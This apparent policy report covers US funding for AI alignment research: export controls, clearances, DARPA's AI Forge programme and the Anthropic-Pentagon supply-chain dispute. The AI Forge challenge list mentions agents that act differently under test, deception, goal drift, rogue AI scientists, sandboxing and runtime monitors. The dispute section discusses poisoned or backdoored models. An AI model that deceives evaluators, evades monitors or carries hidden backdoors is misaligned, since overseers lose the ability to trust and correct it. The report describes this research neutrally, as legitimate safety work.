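**Export controls** restrict the transfer of certain technology to foreign countries. They also apply inside the United States, because the government treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Privately funded laboratories must obey these laws too. Published information and fundamental research are generally exempt. *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), by COGR, an association of research universities, traces that exemption to Reagan's directive. But the directive doesn't mention export controls and left existing statutes in force, so the protection depends on the export regulations.

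Suppose a safety nonprofit has 20 researchers: ten US citizens, four permanent residents and six people on work visas. The table shows how many could work on each kind of project.

| Project | Researchers who could take part | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | 20 | No citizenship requirement |
| Controlled unclassified information | 10 to 20 | Depends on the limits attached to the information |
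| Export-controlled technology | 14 without a licence | Permanent residents count as "US persons" |
| Classified research | At most 10, once cleared | Clearances normally require citizenship |

The 20-person group is only an illustration, because frontier companies and safety nonprofits do not usually publish the citizenship of their staff. The difficulty is real, though, and DARPA cites the "multi-national demographic" of its university partners as a reason for keeping fundamental research open. Counting the people excluded understates the problem in a small group, since one of the six on visas may be the only person who understands the method. The other 14 would also have to keep the restricted work off shared drives and out of ordinary meetings.

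Foreign staff can count against a bidder even before any restriction applies. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, which works on military systems, considers a bidder's plans to help employees become eligible for national security work when it judges proposals. It may also consider whether the bidder has passed technology to foreign governments, or plans to. A nonprofit that supplies testing tools to Britain's AI Security Institute might have to explain that relationship. DARPA's Information Innovation Office did not include these points in its 2025 criteria.

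### Why a nonprofit cannot simply apply for a clearance

An organisation needs a facility clearance before its staff can do classified work. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, on the grounds that it needs access to classified information for a particular piece of work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the organisation's ownership, foreign ties and senior managers, some of whom must hold clearances themselves. A nonprofit with a foreign director might have to reorganise. Once cleared, the organisation can sponsor individual employees. Background investigations for Top Secret clearances commonly take months.

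Newcomers need classified work to get a clearance, but they often need a clearance to bid for that work. Bordeaux, a 36-month programme from DARPA's Information Innovation Office, is a recent example in AI. DARPA publicly describes it only as "cyber security performance in AI". The details are in a classified addendum, which DARPA sends only to bidders who qualify.

DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026) excluded foreign organisations and individuals. Each person reading the addendum had to be a US citizen with a final Top Secret clearance, based on an investigation from the past six years or continuous vetting. The organisation needed a secure room already accredited by the government, and it had to resolve any concerns about foreign ownership. DARPA published the solicitation on March 2, 2026 and asked for the qualifying documents by March 27. Some organisations had applied earlier through a preliminary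 notice, but 25 days would not be enough for an uncleared group to meet these requirements.

DARPA offered each bidder a classified laptop that it had already approved, but the personal paperwork was still heavy. Up to 12 people per bidder could ask for access, and anyone who reported foreign ties had to complete a separate form for each contact and each trip. An AI researcher who attends conferences abroad and writes papers with foreign colleagues could have to complete many of these forms.

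A nonprofit could more realistically contribute to a classified programme by developing a testing method as an unclassified subawardee, while a cleared contractor applied it to the military system. In its 2025 office-wide call, DARPA's Information Innovation Office let bidders divide a proposal into classified and unclassified parts and asked them to put as much as practicable in the unclassified part. The nonprofit could publish its method if DARPA certified its share of the work as fundamental research, but it might never learn how well the method worked on the military system.

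### The 2026 limits on research partners

In 2026, the Pentagon kept the exemption from publication review but tightened its checks on senior researchers' ties to foreign people and institutions. A January memorandum introduced annual spot checks of some awards and a central store of security reviews. In March, the Department of War (2026) issued a new table of risk factors for officials to use when reviewing researchers.

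*Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 13 government lists of prohibited organisations in the new matrix, up from four in 2025. The lists include Chinese military companies, firms under export restrictions and certain foreign universities. A university cannot use Pentagon money for fundamental research with a listed organisation or with its equipment. But officials now look back only five years for old connections, instead of ten.

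The co-authorship rule is the part most likely to affect AI researchers. If a key researcher has written a paper in the past five years with somebody affiliated with a listed organisation, the Pentagon requires measures to reduce the risk, chosen case by case. Officials cannot reject a proposal because of co-authorship alone, and international collaboration without any of the risk factors needs no special measures. But Hogan Lovells points out that modern papers often have many international authors, some of whom contribute very little, and describes the rule as a real challenge for universities.

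These limits are hard to reconcile with Reagan's directive, which allowed only classification or a statute to restrict the conduct of fundamental research. Congress did pass a statute for one of the 13 lists, which names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk, but the ban on working with organisations on the other lists rests on the department's own memoranda. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that it is choosing what to fund and leaves researchers free to do other work with other money, but for a university that depends on defence funding, the effect is much the same as that of a direct restriction.

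In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026), Chairman John Moolenaar promised to write the ban into law so that it would bind later administrations. He and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act on May 14. According to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), the bill would apply to anyone working under a federally funded research award, a much larger group than the key personnel the Pentagon reviews.

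The NSF, one of DARPA's partners in the White House's 2025 recommendation, is planning similar restrictions. According to the Select Committee on China, the NSF's policy would bar senior researchers on its awards from holding posts at listed organisations or taking research support from them. A researcher with such ties would therefore gain little by moving from defence to civilian funding.

In August 2026 the Pentagon also told selected universities to audit their foreign collaborations by the end of the month and end problematic ones, or lose eligibility for future federal research funding. Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) puts the number of universities at 30. All of them had complied by October, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), which reproduces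 the Pentagon's account. Together the universities took more than 80 termination-related actions, some against organisations that were not on the relevant list.

The department praised seven universities, including the University of Southern California, which leads a team in IARPA's BENGAL programme, and the University of Texas at Austin, which worked on Explainable AI. The universities most likely to do government alignment research are therefore already adjusting their foreign partnerships to the Pentagon's wishes.

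### How alignment research would fare

Much alignment research would qualify as fundamental, but whether a project does depends on the model the team studies and the information it receives. The table applies the definitions to five possible projects.

| Project | Likely treatment | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A general interpretability method, tested on an open model | Fundamental | Researchers would ordinarily publish it |
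| The same method, tested on a company's unreleased model | Doubtful if the company controls publication | The definition excludes proprietary research |
| An evaluation of an AI agent that uses controlled military documents | Restricted | The team receives controlled information |
| A weakness in a model that guides a military drone | Restricted, possibly classified | Publication could reveal how a military system performs |
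| A weakness in a commercial model that the military also uses | Arguable | The system is not unique to defence |

A university could lose its exemption by working with a frontier company, even if no military secret is involved. If the company insists on approving every paper, the results no longer count as ones that scientists would ordinarily publish. The partners could instead agree in advance on what the company may withhold and leave the university free to publish the rest. DARPA allows different labels within one team, so it could also label only the university's share as fundamental research.

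A weakness in a shared commercial model is the hardest case in the table. DARPA restricts publication when research is highly likely to disclose performance characteristics of military systems that are "unique and critical to defense". A model that anyone can buy is not unique to defence, so the exemption should cover an attack that works on the public version. Publishing the attack would also help the company and its other customers fix the fault. But an official responsible for a military system built on the model would have good reason to want the paper delayed, and the researchers might not know the system exists.

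A team could also find such a weakness by accident during a fundamental project. If its award has no publication clause, DARPA cannot use the ordinary release process to stop the paper. But Reagan's policy requires agencies to review awards periodically for possible classification, so the government could still classify the finding. A safety group can reduce this risk by refusing controlled data and testing its methods on public models. If DARPA wants to try a method on a fielded system, the group can ask DARPA to pay a cleared organisation to run the test under a separate agreement.

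## AI Forge, the United States programme launched in 2026

DARPA, the NSF and CAISI created AI Forge in response to a 2025 White House request. Only American universities and military academies may lead its one-year research projects. Frontier AI companies advise on the research and supply models, while a nonprofit defence contractor handles the solicitations and agreements. Safety nonprofits have no designated role, although a university can apparently bring one in as a partner.

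### How DARPA chose the research problems

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop for eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and officials from the NSF and NIST. Matthew Marge manages the programme for DARPA, and his slides for an academic conference, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), list no universities among the workshop's participants. The people who would do the research therefore joined after the companies and agencies had agreed on the problems.

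DARPA published those problems on June 1 as a report of 15 challenges, five for each subject in the White House's request. The table summarises them, with an estimate of how much model access each requires. "Replies" means a team could work by sending prompts to a model and reading its replies. "Internals" means it would need the model's parameters and activations, and "training" means it would need to train or alter a model.

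| Area | Challenge | What a team would produce | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal interpretability | Tests of which internal mechanisms cause a decision | Internals |
| Interpretability | Long-horizon failures | Ways to trace a failure back through many steps | Replies |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Software that explains models and verifies the explanations | Replies, ideally internals |
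| Interpretability | Agent interpretability | A record of an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory | Replies, ideally internals |
| Interpretability | Scientific discovery | Ways to judge AI research that experts cannot easily check | Replies |
| Control | Steerability | Models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help | Training |
| Control | Provenance | A history of a system's code, data and components | Developer's records |
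| Control | Sandboxing | Enclosures that limit what an untrusted agent can do | Replies |
| Control | Runtime control | Tools that correct an agent while it works | Replies, ideally internals |
| Control | Predictive evaluation | Tests that predict an agent's behaviour in real use | Replies |
| Robustness | Training data | Training methods that withstand poisoned data | Training |
| Robustness | Adaptive attackers | Defences against attackers that probe and learn | Replies |
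| Robustness | Groups of agents | Protocols that survive the capture of some agents | Replies |
| Robustness | Continual learning | Safeguards for models that keep learning in use | Training |
| Robustness | Benchmarks | Standard measures of resistance to attack | Replies |

Several of these are standard alignment problems in a military setting. Under predictive evaluation, DARPA wants tests that still work when a capable agent knows it is being tested, and attacks that probe for deception and "goal drift". The steerability challenge covers goal misgeneralisation, in which something a model learned in training fails badly in a new situation. The sandboxing challenge includes an automated AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior".

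### The call to universities

On the day it published the challenges, DARPA issued a request for information, which an agency uses to collect facts before it invites bids. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave universities three weeks to describe their AI research in up to eight pages and to rank the three subjects by interest. Each university could send only one response, approved by its vice president for research or an equivalent official. The University of Colorado Boulder's central research office collected contributions from the campus for its response, according to the university's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*.

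DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract containing government clauses within 30 days of winning the work. It asked those that had not to name the terms that slowed them down, such as publication limits or ownership of inventions. It also told universities not to respond if they were unwilling to share their results with the other participants.

Nearly 130 universities responded, according to DARPA. By late August the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, probably much the same group. They included Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Harvard, the military academy at West Point and all four universities that lead teams in IARPA's BENGAL programme. Stanford and Princeton were not listed. One reason for Stanford's absence may be its policy against research that excludes people because of their citizenship, since AI Forge restricts who can be a lead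 researcher by citizenship.

### Riverside Research and the Governing Council

AI Forge runs through a forum, a standing group of universities, companies and agencies. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, manages it, and a company called GovSignals operates its website. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, Riverside issues the calls for proposals, collects the replies, tells teams whether they have won and negotiates with the winners. A Governing Council chooses the projects. DARPA leads it with the NSF as co-leader, and CAISI has a less formal role as a close collaborator. Other government sponsors include IARPA, the Pentagon's AI office, US Cyber Command and the armed services.

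A winning university signs a subcontract with Riverside, so it is a subawardee even though it leads the research. This should save time, because Riverside can use one set of terms for every university and DARPA's contracting staff do not have to negotiate each award themselves.

Riverside is an experienced defence contractor, which some researchers may dislike. In March 2026 it won a contract worth up to $1.9 million from the National Air and Space Intelligence Center. According to HigherGov, the contract is for teams of AI agents that would "accelerate kill chains", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Riverside also does research for DARPA. Govly's *DARPA Awards CARVE Project R&D Contract to Riverside Research Institute* (2026) records an award for turning software code into models that verification tools can analyse. The council's control over selection limits the risk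 that Riverside would favour its own partners, but Riverside decides whether a university may bring in an outside organisation.

### One proposal, from abstract to award

Suppose a professor wants to build a monitor that interrupts an AI agent when it departs from its instructions, which fits the runtime control challenge. The professor's university must first join the forum, which it can do without holding any federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*.

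Each institution may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it submits two, the reviewers read only the first that meets the requirements. At a large university with many AI researchers, administrators will therefore do much of the choosing before the Governing Council sees any abstracts. A professor whose idea is not selected can still join another university's bid without counting against the home institution's limit.

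Applicants submit the five-page abstract with the CVs of the main researchers, a letter of endorsement from the university, an estimate of costs and computing needs, and a list of any existing intellectual property the team will use. The project has a single principal investigator, who is responsible for the research and must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project. It can have any number of co-leads, including researchers from other universities.

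Only US citizens and permanent residents may be principal investigators or co-leads. A researcher on an H-1B work visa could lead the technical work, which might be the most important job in practice, but could not hold either title. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification, an online form and two identity documents, and be approved before the pitch stage. DARPA nevertheless describes AI Forge as fundamental research, which normally carries no citizenship requirements.

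Riverside passes the abstracts to the Governing Council, which invites some teams to a Pitch Day. The professor or a co-lead must present the idea, preferably in person, and the university pays for the trip. The council then picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates the subcontracts. Before the award, the university must show that it meets basic cybersecurity requirements, equivalent to Level 1 of the Pentagon's certification scheme. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

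In its June notice, DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more, and planned several awards a year. It capped awards in the first cycle at $1.5 million, including overheads. The cap excludes computing and model credits, which teams estimate separately with no fixed limit, so nearly all of the $1.5 million can pay for people. This is generous compared with CLARA, whose cap had to cover computing as well. AI Forge is still small for a government programme, since ten awards a year at the cap would cost $15 million, about 0.3% of DARPA's 2026 budget.

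The team must release what it makes under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code, including in commercial products. The forum encourages Apache 2.0, and a team needs government approval to use an equivalent such as MIT or BSD. Apache 2.0 gives users a licence to contributors' patents, which the MIT licence does not mention.

### What frontier companies do

The companies sit on a Scientific Advisory Board, while a separate National Security Advisory Board supplies military and intelligence problems and data. Companies provide credits for using their models, following the precedent of the AI Cyber Challenge. Marge's diagram of the forum also includes computing power and company liaisons. In the diagram, the advisers appear to help select projects, although the council makes the final decision.

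In return, Marge offers the companies intellectual property, early versions of software, access to talented researchers, and security clearances for their facilities through DARPA, so a newcomer would not have to find a sponsor. DARPA also promises companies more credibility in national security work and a chance to help shape the tools for verifying future AI systems. Companies can receive all of this without assigning their own researchers to the projects or accepting a defence contract.

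Credits will not be enough for every challenge in the June report. About half look feasible with a model's replies alone, and several others would be easier with access to its internals. For the rest, a university would have to train its own models, use openly available ones or persuade a company to share more than credits. In the first cycle, the forum offered only cloud computing, not support for machines that teams run themselves. A team can run an open model in the cloud, but DARPA has not described any arrangement for studying the internals of a company's unreleased model.

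### The opening for companies and safety nonprofits

Universities may include subawardees, consultants and industry partners if Riverside approves them. The only organisations the forum excludes as partners are national laboratories, FFRDCs, UARCs and federal agencies other than the military academies. The published answers to bidders' questions do not mention safety nonprofits, but nothing in them would exclude one.

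| Organisation | Lead a project? | Join as a partner? | Other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| US university or military academy | Yes, one abstract per cycle | Yes, on any number of bids | None |
| Frontier AI company | No | With Riverside's approval | Advises; supplies credits and computing |
| Safety nonprofit | No | Apparently, with Riverside's approval | None |
| Defence contractor | No | With Riverside's approval | Riverside manages the forum |
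| FFRDC, UARC or national laboratory | No | No | None announced |
| Other federal agency | No | No | Some sponsor the forum |

The exclusions let some universities bid but not the laboratories they run, such as Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Both laboratories tested other teams' work in TrojAI. Keeping them out of the research would leave them free to do the same in AI Forge, though DARPA has not named an evaluator. In its request for information, DARPA had asked universities about their agreements with UARCs that could help them run large computations, so the total exclusion may have surprised some universities.

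A nonprofit that specialises in attacking systems like the professor's monitor would be a useful partner. A fifth of the budget, $300,000, might pay one or two of its researchers for a year. The nonprofit would be a subcontractor of the university, itself a subcontractor of Riverside. It would have to accept the open licence, and any foreign staff on the project would need approval. Its researchers might not be able to co-lead the project, because the forum's answers mention co-leads only from universities.

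Organisations that specialise in alignment have a modest role in AI Forge. METR, for example, could not lead a project on predictive evaluation, the challenge closest to its ordinary work. A safety nonprofit that wants to lead would do better to apply under the office-wide announcement from the part of DARPA that runs AI Forge.

### The case for relying on universities

Marge argues that companies have enormous computing power but focus narrowly on products, while universities study a much wider range of questions with very little computing power. Ambitious research that needs the largest models and has no quick commercial use is therefore hard to do in either place. In his slides, he contrasts the $3 trillion that he says has already gone into AI with the problems the market "will not solve" by itself, and he proposes to lend universities the results of that spending.

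A second reason to fund universities is talent. In DARPA's announcement, Marge describes universities as the places that "cultivate our nation's future talent", and Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF's technology directorate, also stresses the link between academic talent and the companies' rapid progress. This is probably the best argument for the design, because a grant to a professor can pay to train students who would not otherwise work on these problems, while a grant to a company would mostly pay people who already do. Some of those students will later join the companies, which is presumably why Marge lists talent among the benefits he offers.

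AI Forge is also designed to move fast by government standards. Marge contrasts its six-month cycles with the usual multi-year procurement, and lists seven notable developments between January 2025 and February 2026 to show how quickly new models now appear. Before the White House's request, a policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* had warned that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal work on AI assurance permanently behind. BENGAL's slow start, if IARPA's date is right, supports this warning. AI Forge closed its first cycle less than three months after DARPA first wrote to universities.

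Open licensing and fundamental research make the results useful to people outside the forum, including safety groups that would never take Pentagon money. They also remove most of the ownership disputes a frontier company would have with DARPA, since the company contributes a service and keeps its models. Some people in the alignment community welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a website popular with alignment researchers, reproduces Marge's letter to universities and calls the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

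### The case against

A year is very short for university research, where a professor who wins an award may need months to hire a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student usually needs funding for several years. Explainable AI gave its teams 18 months for the first phase alone. The forum's published procedure ends with the demonstration and includes no renewal, so a team with a promising result would have to compete again or find money elsewhere. Short projects favour groups that already have the people and a half-finished method, and are less suited to the causal interpretability challenge, for which DARPA wants a broadly applicable science of how models behave.

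The council can update the challenges every six months to follow the field, but it will have little evidence about which of its earlier choices worked. Each project takes 12 months, so the council will choose the second round of projects, and perhaps the third, before the first teams have demonstrated anything.

A more basic objection is that much of the leading expertise is outside the institutions that may lead. Marge compares only companies and universities. Safety nonprofits fit neither group, since they have small budgets and focus narrowly on the subjects DARPA wants to fund. His reasons for choosing universities, such as training students, explain why universities should take part, but not why a nonprofit with a better proposal should be ineligible to lead. DARPA could have admitted nonprofits without changing anything else, because its rules treat them as ordinary bidders. The restriction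 does make the forum simpler to run, since each institution has one official contact and submits one abstract.

The companies that advise AI Forge helped to choose problems whose solutions could expose faults in their own products, and they supply the models that many teams will test. An adviser could steer the programme away from an embarrassing question without anyone outside noticing. DARPA also told universities that it would show their responses to national security staff from frontier companies, so a company might learn what a university is planning and do the work first. A company on the advisory board could also seek a subaward in a project it had recommended, and the forum's published answers do not cover this case.

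How serious this is depends on how much influence the advisers have. Government officials make the final choice, and the June report includes questions that companies might find uncomfortable, such as whether their agents behave differently under test. The companies also know more than anyone about how the newest models fail. Publishing the advisers' recommendations and recording when an adviser has a stake in a proposal would answer much of the objection with little effort. Dependence on the companies' goodwill is harder to fix, since a company can fall out with the Pentagon, as Anthropic did.

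### Awards and changes since August 2026

On August 26 the forum's website listed no active projects or published results, although the first cycle had closed. DARPA's programme page still listed no winners in late October, and neither did the forum's front page a month later, 16 months after the White House asked for the programme. Riverside may have made awards anyway, since they would be subawards, which seldom appear in public records. But a university that won $1.5 million would have good reason to announce it.

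GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* sets out nine research challenges for the second cycle, down from 15 in the first. It also adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which concerns whether people can justify their trust in a system as conditions change. The control section now has a challenge on AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves. Checking scientific results that exceed human expertise has moved from interpretability to assurance. CAISI appears under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

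The forum promised to publish its next schedule on October 23, but on November 25 its front page still listed that date as upcoming. Riverside expects to issue a call about every six months, which would put the second in early 2027. Universities that lost in the first cycle or didn't enter it can apply if their ideas fit the new challenges.

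## What frontier AI companies have done when offered defence work

Universities lead the projects in AI Forge, so the programme doesn't directly show whether frontier AI companies would take government money for safety research. The best evidence is what the companies have done with other defence work. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic have all signed agreements to supply models to the Pentagon. Companies have also provided models and advice to DARPA in the AI Cyber Challenge and AI Forge. No frontier company is confirmed to have taken a DARPA or IARPA award for safety research. The closest case is Google's work on the GARD tools, which may have been unpaid.

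### Agreements and usage policies since 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed prototype OTs, the type of agreement that DARPA later offered CLARA bidders, so the legal form is unlikely to be what keeps frontier companies out of DARPA's research programmes.

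The companies had already loosened their rules on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors that November. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

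Anthropic also relaxed its restrictions for the military, but to a lesser extent. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's military policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, which its commercial policy restricted. The military policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model, Claude, or shut it down.

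In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. OpenAI accepted that standard for classified work in February, on the day the government banned Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and that it would run its own safety software. In a memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this software "safety theater".

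| Company | Ceiling of 2025 agreement | Position on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200 million | Refuses mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | $200 million | Accepts any lawful use, with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Google | $200 million | Dropped its weapons pledge; the "any lawful use" rule covers new contracts |
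| xAI | $200 million | Reportedly accepted any lawful use in February 2026 |

### How the Anthropic dispute began

Anthropic had been an unusually close partner of the US government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic and the Pentagon began to disagree in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

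Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought AI made possible forms of domestic surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. His main objection on weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human control, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

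The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

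### The government's case and the company's

The government argues that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Elected leaders and commanders answer for those decisions, and a force that plans around a model needs to know that the supplier will not object partway through an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but saw a risk in relying on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

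The Pentagon also disputed that Anthropic's limits were necessary. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic could fairly ask why the Pentagon then refused to write those limits into the contract. The Pentagon's answer is that a contractual limit would let the company argue over what counts as a violation.

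In a four-page memo, Michael also argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Government lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during operations, because the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. They argued instead that Anthropic could poison a future version before delivering it.

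TrojAI's work on hidden behaviour showed that poisoning is a real possibility, but any supplier's models could be poisoned, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted. Michael based that judgment partly on the company's public statements and partly on the fact that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

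Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It did not claim a right to a Pentagon contract.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws. One is a 2010 law covering the Pentagon's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation under that law before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

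| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| March 26 | Judge Lin temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law |
| April 8 | The appeals court refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 3 | Michael says that the designation still applies |
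| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the designation under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin's March injunction allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means. In April the appeals judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the supply of AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They decided the balance favoured the government but agreed to hear the case quickly.

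Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. In her view, the law was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She cited Michael's friendly email as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

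A week later, Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement was consistent with Judge Lin's ruling, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force and she had no power over it.

The appeals court then upheld it. The 2018 law refers to the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the case depended on whether that requires bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that it does not, writing that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a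 risk simply by being willing to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which sets out both opinions, calls the decision a troubling precedent for defence contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its alarm is unsurprising, but Henderson's point has practical importance for any company that sells AI under a usage policy. The majority relied on courts' usual deference to the executive on national security, and on the view that weighing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's job.

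Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still undecided on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September 10, without waiting for the courts to rule, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to move the rest within weeks. A court victory would now remove the label but probably not bring back much of the business.

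### What the designation means for research

No court has ruled on whether a university or contractor with a defence research award can use Claude or work with Anthropic's staff. For now, the answers depend on the wording of the award and on what the 2018 law covers.

The government's lawyers gave the clearest guidance on the designation's scope while defending the designation under the 2010 law. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an analysis on the law firm Wiley's website, they told the court that it applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a defence contract. Contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, they said, and could use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately objected.

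Those assurances came before the September ruling and concerned the other law. The majority's holding covers the integration of Claude into Pentagon systems "by the Department or its contractors", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In March, a memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the ban into all current and future defence contracts. Lawyers at Blank Rome now advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

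The 2018 law governs procurement, and a grant or an OT is not a procurement contract. A university with a DARPA grant could therefore argue that the designation doesn't apply to it. That argument may not help much, since DARPA negotiates the terms of its OTs and can decline to fund a team whose partner it dislikes. The table gives the likely answers, which are inferences from the rulings and the government's statements.

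| Situation | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor builds Claude into a system for the Pentagon | No | The appeals court upheld this exclusion |
| Anthropic is a paid subcontractor on a defence procurement contract | No | The designation excludes it as a supplier |
| Anthropic is a subawardee on a DARPA grant or OT | Very unlikely | DARPA can refuse the partner even if the law does not |
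| A university team uses Claude to write its analysis code | Probably | Nothing reaches the Pentagon's systems, but the award may contain a ban |
| A team tests its own safety tool on Claude | Unclear | Claude is the subject of the research, but the agency may still object |
| An Anthropic researcher co-writes a paper without payment | Probably | There is no subcontract and no product |
| A university uses Claude on an NSF grant | Probably | The designation is the Pentagon's, though the NSF could set its own rule |

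A cautious university would ask the contracting officer for written permission before using Claude. Many will find it easier to choose another model, particularly if administrators fear for the university's other defence awards. AI Forge teams might then build and test their monitors on models from Anthropic's competitors. A tool that works on one company's models may fail on another's, so the results would be less general.

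Losing Anthropic's researchers probably matters more than losing its model. The company has one of the best-known interpretability groups, and it led the research on hidden behaviour in language models that TrojAI's final report describes. Informal contact is still possible, but the Pentagon is unlikely to pay for the group's help while the label stands. Michael is also the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office oversees DARPA, so a DARPA programme manager who wanted to fund Anthropic would be asking to pay a company that Michael has described as hostile.

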